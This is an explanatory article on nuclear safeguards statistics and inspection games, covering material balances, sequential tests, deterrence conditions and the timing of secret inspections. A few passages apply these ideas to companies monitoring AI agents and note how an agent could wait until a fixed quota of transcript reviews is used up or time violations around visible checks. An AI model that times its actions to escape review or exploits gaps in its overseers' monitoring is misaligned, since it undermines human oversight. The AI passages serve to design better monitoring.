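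But a state can take even less from each container. Eight kilograms spread over all 400 containers is 20 grams from each, or 1 per cent, and a single measurement may not be accurate enough to reveal that. The operator has a recorded value for every container, so the inspector measures some of them and looks for a pattern in the differences. If the operator's values are consistently higher, the small differences add up. The inspector scales them up to the whole plant, and the manual calls the result D.

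More measurements improve D only up to a point. Random errors tend to cancel, so an error of 2 per cent on each container shrinks to 0.3 per cent in the average of 44. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale that makes the same error 44 times. Systematic errors dominate in the manual's example of a plant that makes fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. If the state hides a loss of 5 kilograms of plutonium there in small falsifications, inspectors using D detect it only 17 per cent of the time, even though they take hundreds of measurements.

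### The material balance

A state does not have to falsify anything. It can remove material from the process, keep honest books and hope that everyone blames the gap on measurement error. Inspectors look for this with a material balance. Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), define it for a particular part of a plant, the material balance area, and a particular length of time, the material balance period. The material unaccounted for is

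MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

where shipments include measured waste. With perfect measurements and no loss, MUF would be zero.

The manual gives an example with an opening stock of 1,000 units, receipts of 500 and shipments of 800. The closing stock should be 700, but the state has removed 100. How the removal shows up depends on what the state records.

| What the state records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
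|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing stock of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false closing stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments overstated by 20 and closing stock by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

MUF reveals only losses that appear in the operator's records, while D reveals only false entries in those records. Subtracting D from MUF corrects the operator's balance with the inspectors' measurements, and the result is 100 whichever way the state hides the loss. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* reports that earlier papers had found, under appropriate assumptions, that a test based on MUF − D was the best for a single period.

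Measurements have errors, so MUF is almost never zero. Its standard deviation, σ, combines the errors in all the weighings, samples and laboratory analyses that go into the balance. Statisticians usually treat MUF as normally distributed, with a mean of zero if nothing is missing and M if the state has removed M kilograms.

The inspector raises an alarm when MUF exceeds some multiple z of its standard deviation. Only a positive MUF suggests a loss, so the test is one-sided, and a z of 1.645 gives the IAEA's usual 5 per cent of false alarms. The probability of detecting a loss of M is then

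1 − β = Φ(M/σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If σ is large compared with M, the detection probability is hardly higher than the false alarm probability.

At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a σ of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms. Inspectors would raise an alarm when MUF exceeded about 132 kilograms.

| Plutonium missing | Probability of an alarm |
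|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 160 kg | 64% |
| 240 kg | 91% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The loss of one significant quantity raises the chance of an alarm by only about one percentage point. The chance of an alarm reaches 95 per cent only if the state takes about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Detecting the loss of 8 kilograms with 95 per cent probability, while keeping false alarms at 5 per cent, would require reducing σ to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of what the plant handles. The manual gives 0.3 per cent as the standard that most uranium fuel plants could easily meet. At that accuracy, a plutonium plant of this size would detect the loss of 8 kilograms only about 9 per cent of the time.

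Sending more inspectors to the plant cannot fix this, because σ depends mostly on the operator's instruments. Even if a plant passes the test every year, that is not much evidence that all its plutonium is there.

A MUF can be uninformative even at a much smaller plant. The mixed-oxide plant in the manual has a σ of about 3.3 kilograms. If its MUF were 4.2 kilograms, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true loss would run from −2.2 to 10.6 kilograms. That range includes both zero and a significant quantity, so the inspectors could not rule out either no theft or the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. The manual suggests drawing the interval on a line with zero and the goal amount marked, which conveys an inconclusive result more accurately than reporting "no alarm".

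### Where a state would take the material from

Inspectors use the item checks and the material balance together, and a state would look for the mix of falsified containers and losses through MUF that is least likely to be detected. The manual finds this mix by trial and error. It divides the goal amount between the two methods in steps of a tenth and calculates the probability of escaping detection for each split.

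At the uranium plant, the state does best by combining the two methods. It takes 1,050 of the 1,500 kilograms by falsifying containers and lets the other 450 appear in MUF. This gives it a 7 per cent chance of escaping detection, only slightly more than the 5 per cent the inspectors planned for.

At the mixed-oxide plant, by contrast, the state's best choice is to take all 8 kilograms through MUF and falsify nothing, which gives it a 59 per cent chance of escaping detection. This assumes a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, inspectors would catch the state somewhat more often. Checking more containers would not help, because the state falsifies none of them. The inspectors could even check fewer, and the state would have no reason to change its plan until the miss probability of the item checks had risen from 20 to 34 per cent.

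A high detection probability for one method is therefore little guide to the probability for the plant as a whole. An inspectorate that reported only its item checks at the mixed-oxide plant could quote a detection probability of 80 per cent, although a well-informed state would face a risk of detection of about 41 per cent.

### One balance a year or twelve

A yearly balance also comes too late for abrupt diversion, since a state may need only days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. Closing the balance more often gives earlier alarms, but it can make protracted diversion harder to detect.

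The plant with a σ of 80 kilograms a year shows why. Suppose that inspectors could close the balance every month, that the measurement errors in different months are independent and equally large, and that the stock in between can be measured exactly. Each monthly MUF then has a standard deviation of 80/√12, or about 23 kilograms. If each monthly test had a 5 per cent false alarm probability, a plant with no diversion would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one alarm in a year. To keep the yearly probability at 5 per cent, each monthly test needs a z of about 2.63, which puts the alarm threshold at about 61 kilograms.

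Inspectors could also run both tests and allow each half of the false alarm probability. The table compares the three plans, each with a false alarm probability of at most 5 per cent a year.

| Loss | One yearly test | Twelve monthly tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg, all in one month | 35% | 96% | at least 93% |
| 100 kg, spread evenly over the year | 35% | 13% | at least 24% |
| 263 kg, spread evenly over the year | 95% | 43% | at least 91% |

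Monthly tests are far better than a yearly test at catching an abrupt loss of 100 kilograms, which they catch within weeks, but far worse at catching a slow loss. A state that takes 263 kilograms over a year removes about 22 kilograms a month, which is less than one standard deviation of the monthly MUF, so no single month looks very suspicious. The yearly test adds up the months, and the losses accumulate faster than the random errors because some of the errors cancel.

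Running both tests gives a chance of detecting the abrupt loss, or the larger slow one, that is only a few percentage points lower than the better single test for each, so inspectors can have early alarms without giving up much sensitivity. But running both doesn't help detect the loss of a single significant quantity. Even if the state took all 8 kilograms in one month, the twelve monthly tests would raise an alarm only about 6 per cent of the time, the same as the yearly test.

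The comparison makes monthly balances look better than they are, because it ignores the errors in real stocktakings. If the operator overestimates the stock at the end of January, January's MUF comes out too low and February's too high by the same amount. Over the year the two errors cancel, and only the errors in the first and last stocktakings remain, but a month tested on its own includes both of its stocktaking errors in full. If the 80 kilograms came entirely from a persistent error, with one instrument off by the same percentage all year, each month would be off by about 7 kilograms in the same direction. An abrupt loss would then stand out against the other months, while a slow, steady one would look the same as the instrument's error.

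Avenhaus and Jaech's 1981 paper is about dividing balances in time or between parts of a plant. *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* treats the division in time as a contest between an inspector and an operator. In one version, the inspector's best test is cumulative MUF, the sum over all periods, which amounts to ignoring the intermediate stocktakings. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) also treats material accountancy as a statistical test extended into a game.

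The reason is easiest to see with equal, independent errors. If the inspector tests only the sum, the detection probability depends only on the total loss, so the operator gains nothing by rearranging it. If the operator spreads the loss evenly, every month is equally informative, and the inspector's best test is to add the monthly results with equal weight. Neither side can therefore do better by changing its choice alone. With unequal or correlated errors, the operator spreads the loss unevenly to match them, but the best test is still the sum.

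This result depends on some strong assumptions. The operator decides on the whole diversion plan at the start and can't change it later. The total loss and the yearly false alarm probability are fixed, and the errors follow a normal distribution whose spread the inspector knows. The most important assumption is that it doesn't matter when the inspector detects the loss, as long as it happens by the end of the year. That may be reasonable for a state that collects material slowly over several years, but not for abrupt diversion, where inspectors worry about detecting the loss in time. The same work also analyzes a game in which early detection matters and the operator can abandon a diversion after seeing a suspiciously high MUF. An inspector who waits for the yearly sum would do badly in that game, because the alarm can't come before the end of the year.

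### Near-real-time accountancy

No plant could shut down every month for a full stocktaking. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdowns by measuring the material in tanks and pipes while the plant is running. A computer combines these readings with the recorded transfers to produce a new balance every week or even every day. The estimate of the material in process is rougher than one from a full stocktaking, but it is available much sooner.

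Much of the American work took place at Los Alamos, which the Department of Energy had made its lead laboratory for designing such accounting systems. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980) examined near-real-time systems for the large plants they expected in the future. Cobb, Dayem and Baker's *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* describes trials at a reprocessing plant, the kind of plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. In each trial, the operators ran uranium solutions through two of the plutonium purification stages continuously for a week. The plant's computer collected the data, and the researchers staged diversions to see what their analysis would detect. Most of the instruments were designed for process control rather than accounting.

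Inspectors who receive a balance every day need a rule for combining it with the earlier ones. Shipley (1981), in *Decision-Directed Materials Accounting Procedures*, contrasts daily balances with those taken every six months or every year, where the data are relatively straightforward to analyze. Frequent balances raise the questions of how to get the most information from the sequence and how the people who receive the results should act on them.

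Statisticians answered with sequential tests, which reassess the evidence after every balance. The sequential probability ratio test compares how likely the balances so far would be if material were disappearing with how likely they would be if nothing were wrong. It stops when the evidence is strong enough either way. Page's test keeps a running total, to which it adds each new MUF minus a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a set level.

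Page's test can detect a slow loss that separate monthly tests miss. At the plant in the example, suppose the allowance is 10 kilograms and the alarm level is 95 kilograms, so that measurement error alone would cause an alarm about once in twenty years. With the allowance subtracted each month, MUFs of 35, 40, 30 and 40 kilograms would bring the running total to 25, 55, 75 and then 105. The alarm would come in the fourth month, although all four MUFs are well below the 61 kilograms that would set off a single monthly test. A state that removed 22 kilograms every month would trigger the alarm after about eight months on average, by which time it would have around 180 kilograms of plutonium.

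An alarm at eight months comes earlier than the yearly test's would, but still far too late to stop the first bomb. Page's test would also have missed more of these slow diversions by the end of the year than the yearly test would, because resetting the total discards evidence that the yearly sum keeps.

In *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, Markin and Shipley (1982) compared the sequential probability ratio test, Page's test and a modified Page's test on the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt loss. These measures correspond closely to the detection time and detection probability in the IAEA's targets, and a test that does well on one measure may not do well on the other.

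*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* says more bluntly that safeguards have no single objective and that inspectors cannot have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection. It therefore compares the common tests numerically, using idealised data from an industrial-scale reprocessing plant to calculate how many periods each takes on average to detect a protracted loss. It does not conclude which test inspectors should use. That choice depends on how they expect a state to divert material, and a state that knows which test they have chosen can plan around it.

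## Inspection games and the detection probability that deters, 1962 to 2016

Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) is probably the first published analysis of a violator who plans around the inspector, and it predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dresher, who worked at the American research institute RAND, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. These might be weapons coming off an assembly line under a treaty that limits production, or tremors recorded under a nuclear test ban, any of which could be an earthquake or a secret explosion. He allowed for a country that tampers with the items or events to make detection less likely.

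Suppose a test ban allows one visit, and instruments will record two tremors. If the country knows which tremor the inspector will visit, it can time its test to be the other one. The inspector therefore has to choose at random, with probabilities that make neither moment attractive for a test. This is a game in the mathematical sense, because each side's best choice depends on the other's. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

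In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis restate Dresher's problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can inspect on only some of the days. The smuggler sees each inspection as it happens and may make one run. The inspector scores 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler gets through, and q, between 0 and 1, if the smuggler never tries. The smuggler loses whatever the inspector scores. Dresher solved the game for q = ½ and q = 1, and Michael Maschler later solved it for every value.

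The number q is also the detection probability needed to deter the smuggler. A smuggler who stays honest loses q for certain, while one who makes a run loses 1 if the inspector is there. The run is worthwhile only if the probability of meeting the inspector is below q. The inspector's target therefore depends on how much the smuggler values success and fears capture, which measurements at the border cannot reveal.

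### The deterrence condition

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the simplest version for arms control. Only the outcome matters, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Payoff to the state | Payoff to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The state complies | 0 | 0 |
| It violates and the inspector detects it | −b | −a |
| It violates and the inspector misses it | d | −c |

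Here b is the penalty for a detected violation and d is the gain from an undetected one. The inspector also loses from a detected violation, because its first aim was to prevent violations, but it loses more from an undetected one.

If the inspector misses violations with probability β, a state that violates can expect

−b(1 − β) + dβ

The state complies if this is below zero, which is what it gets for complying. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

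β < b/(b + d)

To deter a violation, the detection probability has to exceed d/(b + d), where d is the state's gain from a successful violation and b is its loss from the penalty if it is caught. If d is twice b, inspectors need to detect more than two violations in three.

In the earlier example, a state has to empty four of the 400 containers in a plutonium store to collect 8 kilograms. The table uses the condition and the sampling formula to show how many containers inspectors would have to test there to reach the required detection probability.

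| Gain relative to penalty | Detection probability needed | Containers to test, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 39 |
| Equal | 50% | 64 |
| Twice | 67% | 96 |
| 9 times | 90% | 175 |
| 19 times | 95% | 211 |
| 99 times | 99% | 274 |

A detection probability of 90 per cent deters a state only if the gain is less than nine times the penalty. At 50 per cent, the gain must be less than the penalty itself. The IAEA did not derive its goal of 90 to 95 per cent this way, but if the goal is meant to deter, it implies that no state values a first bomb at more than 9 to 19 times the penalty for being caught. At the mixed-oxide fuel plant where a well-informed state faced a detection risk of about 41 per cent, inspections would deter only a state whose gain was less than about 0.7 times the penalty.

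The inspectorate controls only one side of this condition. It can reduce β by testing more containers, but the penalty depends on what other governments do after its report. If they respond half as severely as a state expected, the largest gain that a given inspection plan deters is halved. A vote in the Security Council can therefore remove the inspectorate's deterrent effect even if it meets its detection target every year.

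The gain also depends on the size of the violation. A state that takes 2 kilograms of plutonium runs a smaller risk of detection than one that takes 8, but 2 kilograms may be of little use to it. For inspections to deter, the condition has to hold for every size of diversion the state might consider, because both the gain and the detection probability vary with size. The calculation also assumes that the violator weighs gains against penalties, which is presumably true of a government but may not be true of an AI agent.

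Avenhaus and Krieger use the condition to define two words that officials often apply loosely to safeguards. An inspection system is effective if compliance is the state's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. Effectiveness in this sense is all or nothing. If the gain is ten times the penalty, a system that detects 90 per cent of violations fails to deter, and one that detects 92 per cent succeeds. An inspectorate that knew the payoffs exactly would have no reason to exceed the minimum that deters, but one that has to guess them needs a margin.

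### What false alarms change

A false alarm costs both sides something. The state has to open its plant and its books to an investigation, and the inspector spends time and credibility. Avenhaus writes the state's cost as f and the inspector's as e, and assumes that both are smaller than the cost of a real, detected violation. If false alarms occur with probability α, a state that complies can no longer expect zero. It expects −fα, and the condition becomes

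β < (b − fα)/(b + d)

Compliance is now slightly less attractive, so violation has to become less attractive too. At the IAEA's usual false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, the limit on β falls by less than a twentieth of its value, because f is less than b. If the gain is nine times the penalty, for example, the limit falls from 10 per cent but stays above 9.5 per cent.

False alarms matter much more when the test is weak, because inspectors can then reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms. At the large plutonium plant discussed earlier, measurement error has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms a year. If the state's gain from removing material equals the penalty for being caught, and a false alarm harms the state a fifth as much as the penalty, inspectors need to detect the removal of 80 kilograms slightly more than half the time to deter it. With a false alarm rate of 5 per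 cent, they detect it only 26 per cent of the time. To detect it often enough, they would have to lower the alarm threshold until they had false alarms in about 17 per cent of years when nothing was removed. To deter the removal of 8 kilograms for the same gain, they would have to accept false alarms in about half of such years.

False alarms also make full compliance unstable if the inspector is free to decide each time whether to verify. Suppose the state is certain to comply. Verification can then produce nothing except false alarms, so the inspector does better to stay at home. But if the inspector stays at home, the state does better to violate. Once the state violates, the inspector wants to verify again, and once the inspector verifies, the state wants to comply. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, and the state violates with a probability v given by

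1/v = 1 + (c − a)(1 − β)/(eα)

In an invented example, each side loses 1 from a false alarm and 10 from a detected violation. If a violation goes undetected, the inspector loses 20 and the state gains 20. With a 10 per cent chance of a miss (β) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the inspector verifies about 74 per cent of the time and the state violates about once in 181 opportunities. The deterrence condition holds because β is well below the limit of about 33 per cent, but the state still sometimes violates because the inspector doesn't always verify.

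The penalty b does not appear in the formula for v, so if other governments doubled it to 20, the state would violate just as often as before. The inspector, however, would verify only about 56 per cent of the time. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, attribute the corresponding claim about crime to George Tsebelis, who argued that heavier penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. The result depends on the inspector verifying less often when the penalty rises.

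### Announcing the strategy in advance

An inspector can avoid this outcome by publicly committing in advance to the probabilities with which it will inspect, while keeping the dates secret. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, noticed that the inspector can announce its strategy beforehand, but the inspected party can hardly announce that it intends to break its word, because it has already promised to comply.

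With the payoffs in the example, suppose the inspector commits to verifying every time, using the same test as before. A state that complies now expects to lose 0.05, from the occasional false alarm. Violating would give it an expected payoff of −10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1, a loss of 7, so it complies. The inspector's expected loss falls from 0.11 to 0.05, because only false alarms now cause it any loss. Committing to verify 75 per cent of the time would also be enough. That is only slightly more often than the inspector verified without the commitment, but the state now has no reason to violate.

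In Avenhaus's version, the inspector always verifies, and it chooses and announces the false alarm probability. Accepting more false alarms means missing fewer violations, and at some level, α₀, complying becomes as good for the state as violating. The inspector chooses α₀ because anything higher would only add false alarms.

A state that is indifferent between complying and violating still complies in equilibrium. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains that if it did not, the inspector could commit to inspecting very slightly more, which would make compliance strictly better for the state. In practice, an inspector would inspect slightly more than the level that leaves the state indifferent. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, applied the same principle to inspections that continue over time and can raise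 false alarms, and found that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party behaves legally.

Avenhaus and Krieger point out that an announcement makes no difference in games where one side's loss is always the other's gain, because each side can then secure its best result even if the opponent knows its strategy. An announcement helps here because both sides prefer compliance to a detected violation, and both want to avoid false alarms.

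The announcement is hard to make credible because, once the state complies, the inspector is as tempted as before to skip inspections. Von Stengel suggests letting a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose probabilities the other side can check, decide in each period whether to inspect. The inspection days agreed for each nuclear facility partly serve this purpose. But in 1981 the IAEA carried out only about half of them, and a state that noticed would have had reason to doubt the rest of the announcement. A company that monitors AI agents might be similarly tempted to cut back after a quiet year.

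### Few inspections and many opportunities

Dresher's game allows at most one violation, but in a protracted diversion the state acts repeatedly, and the last theft, which completes the material for a bomb, may be worth more than all the others. Von Stengel extended the game to cover this case. The inspector has m inspections over n periods, and the state intends up to k violations, each with its own reward. The state sees every inspection. The inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period, and the game then ends with a penalty for the state. If the inspector does not inspect in a period, it never learns whether a violation took place then.

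The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. The state gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 from a caught one. The table gives the inspector's payoff for each combination of choices in the first period. The state's payoff is the negative of the inspector's.

| | State complies in period 1 | State violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
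| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector inspects and finds nothing, it has no inspection left, so the state safely violates in period 2 and the top-left payoff is −1. If both wait, the inspector is certain to inspect in period 2, so the state complies and the payoff is 0.

Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects in period 1. The inspector's expected payoff is −p if the state complies in period 1, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the state violates. The inspector chooses p so that the state is indifferent between the two, so −p = 2p − 1 and p = ⅓. By the same reasoning, the state violates in period 1 with probability ⅓. The inspector's expected payoff is −⅓, so the state can expect a third of the value of a successful violation.

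Larger games build on this one. In a game with three periods, one inspection and two intended violations worth 1 each, the cells of the first-period table contain the values of the two-period games that may follow.

| | State complies in period 1 | State violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | −⅓ | −1⅓ |

The −2 is the payoff from two violations that are safe because the inspector has already used its only visit. The −⅓ is the value of the two-period game, and −1⅓ is that value plus the loss from a violation that has already succeeded. The same kind of equation gives p = ¼ and an expected payoff of −¾.

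If the inspector waits in period 1, it inspects in period 2 with probability ⅓, as in the smaller game. Overall, it uses its inspection in periods 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. The result can be checked by calculating the average payoff to a state that violates in the first two periods. The state loses 1 if the inspection comes in period 1, breaks even if it comes in period 2, and gains 2 if it comes in period 3. The average is −¼ + 0 + 1, or ¾.

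Von Stengel's main result is that the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations the state intends or what each is worth. If the first theft in the three-period game is worth nothing and only the second completes a bomb, the state's expected gain drops from ¾ to ¼, but the best schedule is still ¼, ¼ and ½. This is useful because the inspector can follow the same plan without knowing whether it has already missed a theft.

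The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. If the last kilograms needed for a bomb are worth twice as much to a state as the first few, the penalty for being caught taking them must also be twice as large. Von Stengel proves that under any other penalty rule, the best schedule would depend on things the inspector cannot see.

For larger numbers there is a formula. If B is the ratio of penalty to reward, the probability of inspecting in the current period is

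p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × B^(m − i) for i from 0 to m

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. If capture ends the game without any further penalty, B is zero and p is simply m/n, so three inspections in twelve months mean a one-in-four chance in the first month. If the penalty equals the reward, p falls to about 22 per cent in the first month, because the inspector saves more of its visits for later.

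Three inspections a year would not deter this state, because its expected gain from a single violation would still be about 0.55 times the reward. Six inspections reduce the gain to about 0.18 times the reward, and nine reduce it to about 0.014. The gain reaches zero only when the inspector can inspect every month.

Inspector leadership helps here as well. In a version of the two-period game where a caught violation costs the inspector half as much as a missed one, the state violates in period 1 two-thirds of the time if the inspector announces nothing, and in about 78 per cent of games overall. If the inspector instead announces and commits to the same one-third chance of inspecting first, the state complies in period 1. It then violates in period 2 only if the inspector has already used its visit, which happens a third of the time. The inspector's expected loss falls from ⅔ to ⅓, although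 it inspects no more often.

The remaining violations occur because the state can count inspections, wait for the last one and break the treaty the day after. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspection, with a public randomising device, rather than a fixed number of visits. The state would then never know that the inspector had no visits left. The same advice would apply to an AI company that reviews a fixed quota of transcripts each week, so that its agents cannot tell when the reviewers have finished.

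In these games, an inspection that comes one period late finds nothing, but a nuclear inspector may discover a theft months afterwards. The timing of nuclear inspections therefore needs separate models.

### When nobody knows the payoffs

The obvious objection is that nobody knows b and d. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications the payoffs "can be estimated only very roughly or not at all". They note that for a single state, choosing payoffs amounts to choosing a required detection probability, so an inspectorate could skip the payoffs and set the probability directly. This fails for several states with different incentives, because the probability that deters one may not deter another. IAEA administrators wanted to set the probability directly anyway, and said they had good reasons. The American statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution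 of a political problem".

The objection is most serious where penalties are weak. As b approaches zero, the required detection probability d/(b + d) approaches 100 per cent. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Haphuriwat and colleagues that used a model with retaliation. The study found that unless the inspector could impose heavy penalties on the violator, it would probably need 100 per cent inspection, and partial inspection might not deter violations in practice even though it could in theory.

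More inspection does not always help either. Deutsch and colleagues studied an inspector who divides an inspection budget among several sites. As the inspector covers the most tempting sites better, the violator shifts some of its attempts to sites with no coverage. At certain levels, a small increase in the budget leaves the inspector worse off.

If inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations but a government believes they detect half, inspections will deter it only if the gain from a violation is less than the penalty. Kolokoltsov and colleagues drop the assumption that people know the game they are playing. In their model, members of a large population notice how others fare and copy what seems to work. Breaking the law is more profitable on average as long as the chance of capture is below the criminal profit divided by the sum of the profit and the fine. This is the same deterrence condition,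 but nobody in the model has to calculate it. The result depends on a large population with plenty of experience to learn from. Very few governments have tried to divert plutonium from a safeguarded plant, so other governments cannot learn much from them.

The modellers answer that a model can be useful without supplying exact numbers. Avenhaus distinguishes operational, structural and conceptual models. Operational models give concrete advice, and structural models show how the best strategy depends on the assumptions. Conceptual models, such as the one that yields the deterrence condition, explain what kind of problem inspection is.

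Avenhaus's operational example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the payoffs are known because the operator publishes the fare and the fine. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked should equal the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 marks and a fine of 60, inspectors should check one passenger in twenty. Munich's actual figures came close to this rule. The model was less accurate about revenue, even with known payoffs. It predicts that fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, and that the inspectors took too little account of how passengers differ.

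Some results do not depend on the payoffs. In several of the games that Avenhaus and Krieger analyse, the best inspection plan against a state that violates is also an equilibrium plan against one that complies, so inspectors can follow it without knowing which kind of state they face.

Officials have also objected to the assumption that a state that has ratified a treaty might cheat. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what a state would gain by cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger quote Hans Grümm's 1983 comparison with airport security, which has to assume that any handbag might contain something prohibited, without suspecting any particular passenger.

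Rough estimates of the payoffs can still narrow the target. Suppose officials agree only that the gain from a bomb is between 5 and 20 times the penalty. The required detection probability is then between 83 and 95 per cent, and inspectors at the store with 400 containers would test between about 144 and 213 of them. Quadrupling the ratio of gain to penalty therefore increases the workload by about half. If some officials think there would be no penalty, however, the upper end of the range rises to all 400 containers.

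## Inspection games about timing, 1982 to 2026

The seriousness of discovering a diversion late depends on how much time the state has gained. Models of timing assume that a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to detect any violation that has begun. They also assume that the inspector makes a few shorter visits before then, called interim inspections, and that the first one after a violation starts will detect it. The violator chooses a starting date that makes the delay between the start and detection as long as possible, while the inspector chooses the dates of the interim inspections to keep that delay short.

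Engineers had studied much the same problem. Derman in 1961 and Diamond in 1982 considered a machine that may break down unnoticed, with losses that grow until somebody checks it. A cautious engineer assumes the breakdown will come at the worst possible moment, which amounts to planning against an opponent. Avenhaus and Krieger present Diamond's solution and extend it to safeguards.

### A visit the violator can see

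Let the year have length 1, with one interim inspection at time t. A violator who knows t can sensibly start either at the beginning of the year, which delays detection by t, or just after the inspection, which delays it by 1 − t. The inspector does best to visit at mid-year, which limits the delay to 0.5, or six months.

Keeping the date secret does not help if the violator will notice the visit when it happens. The violator can toss a coin on the first day and either start at once or wait until the inspector has left. Its expected delay is then

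½t + ½(1 − t) = ½

whatever date the inspector has chosen. Avenhaus and Krieger note that practitioners sometimes expect random dates to give an inspector some advantage, but in this game they give none. The inspector can announce the mid-year date and lose nothing.

### A visit at a secret date

An inspector can do better if the violator cannot tell whether the inspection has already taken place. Avenhaus and Krieger associate this case with instruments and remote surveillance rather than on-site inspectors. It may also apply to a company that reviews stored records of its AI agents' work, as long as the agents cannot tell when a review has happened.

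However, the inspector has to choose the probability of each date carefully. If every date in the year is equally likely, a violator who starts on the first day still expects a delay of 0.5, the same as with an announced visit at mid-year.

The right odds leave the violator with no reason to prefer one starting date to another. Let q(t) be the probability density of the visit, and suppose the violator considers postponing its start from s by a very short time, ds. If the visit does not fall within that time, postponing shortens the delay by ds. If it does, which has probability q(s)ds, the violator avoids the visit and gains a delay of 1 − s, because the next inspection is at the end of the year. The gain and the loss balance when

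q(s)(1 − s) = 1, so q(t) = 1/(1 − t)

The density integrates to −ln(1 − T) over the possible inspection dates, where T is the latest. This total must equal 1, so T is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The inspector therefore visits in the first 63 per cent of the year, with later dates in that range more likely than earlier ones.

To find the delay, consider a violator who starts at s, before T. Without an interim inspection, the delay would be 1 − s. A visit at a later date t shortens it by 1 − t. Multiplying that saving by the density 1/(1 − t) gives exactly 1, so the expected saving is the length of time from s to T. The expected delay is

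(1 − s) − (T − s) = 1 − T = 1/e ≈ 0.37

The expected delay is the same for any starting date up to T. A violator who starts after T does worse, because the end of the year is then less than 1/e of a year away. One secret visit therefore keeps the expected delay to 4.4 months, compared with six months for a visible one.

No other plan can guarantee a shorter expected delay, because the violator can randomise too. It starts on the first day with probability 1/e and otherwise picks a later date at random, so that the probability of having started by time s is 1/(e(1 − s)), which reaches 1 at T. The year-end inspection then comes an average of 2/e after the start. An interim visit at time t before T shortens the delay by 1 − t if the violation has begun, so it cuts the expected delay by 1/e, to 1/e. A visit after T cuts it by less. The cut-off of 1 − 1/e and the delay of 1/e both match Diamond's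 solution as Avenhaus and Krieger give it.

The inspector can easily carry out this plan by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1 and visiting at time 1 − e^(−U). For example, a draw of 0.5 puts the visit 0.39 of the way through the year, in late May.

Inspectors and plant operators cannot always manage a visit at an arbitrary moment. Krieger's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (2008) analyses the case where only certain dates are possible. If the inspector can come only at the end of the first, second or third quarter, the best probabilities for those dates are ⅓, ½ and ⅙, and the expected delay is 0.458 of a year. With 12 possible dates the delay falls to 0.392, and with 100 to 0.371. A dozen possible dates therefore provide about four-fifths of the benefit of complete freedom. Krieger warns against applying the continuous-time formula when the dates are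 limited, because the best probabilities differ.

### Several visits

Diamond solved the game for any number of secret visits. The table compares his results with those for visible visits, which the inspector should space evenly through the year.

| Interim inspections a year | Expected delay if visible | Expected delay if secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.6 months |
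| 3 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months |
| 12 | 0.9 months | 0.5 months |

With k visible visits, the detection delay is 1/(k + 1) of a year, but if the visits are secret it quickly approaches 1/(2k + ⅔) as k grows, which is roughly half as long. A violator who sees the inspector leave can start immediately and has the whole interval before the next visit, while one who can't see the visits starts at an unknown point in an interval and has about half of it left on average.

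The secret dates are random but not independent. With two visits, a single random draw determines both dates, with the first in the first 5.0 months and the second between 5.0 and 9.4 months. Choosing them separately could leave long gaps.

Avenhaus points out that secrecy also reduces the number of inspections needed for deterrence. Suppose a violator would gain steadily until the inspector detected the violation, and would then incur a fixed penalty. It complies if the penalty exceeds the gain it expects before detection. If the penalty equals one month's gain, the expected delay before detection has to be below one month, which takes twelve visible visits a year but only six secret ones.

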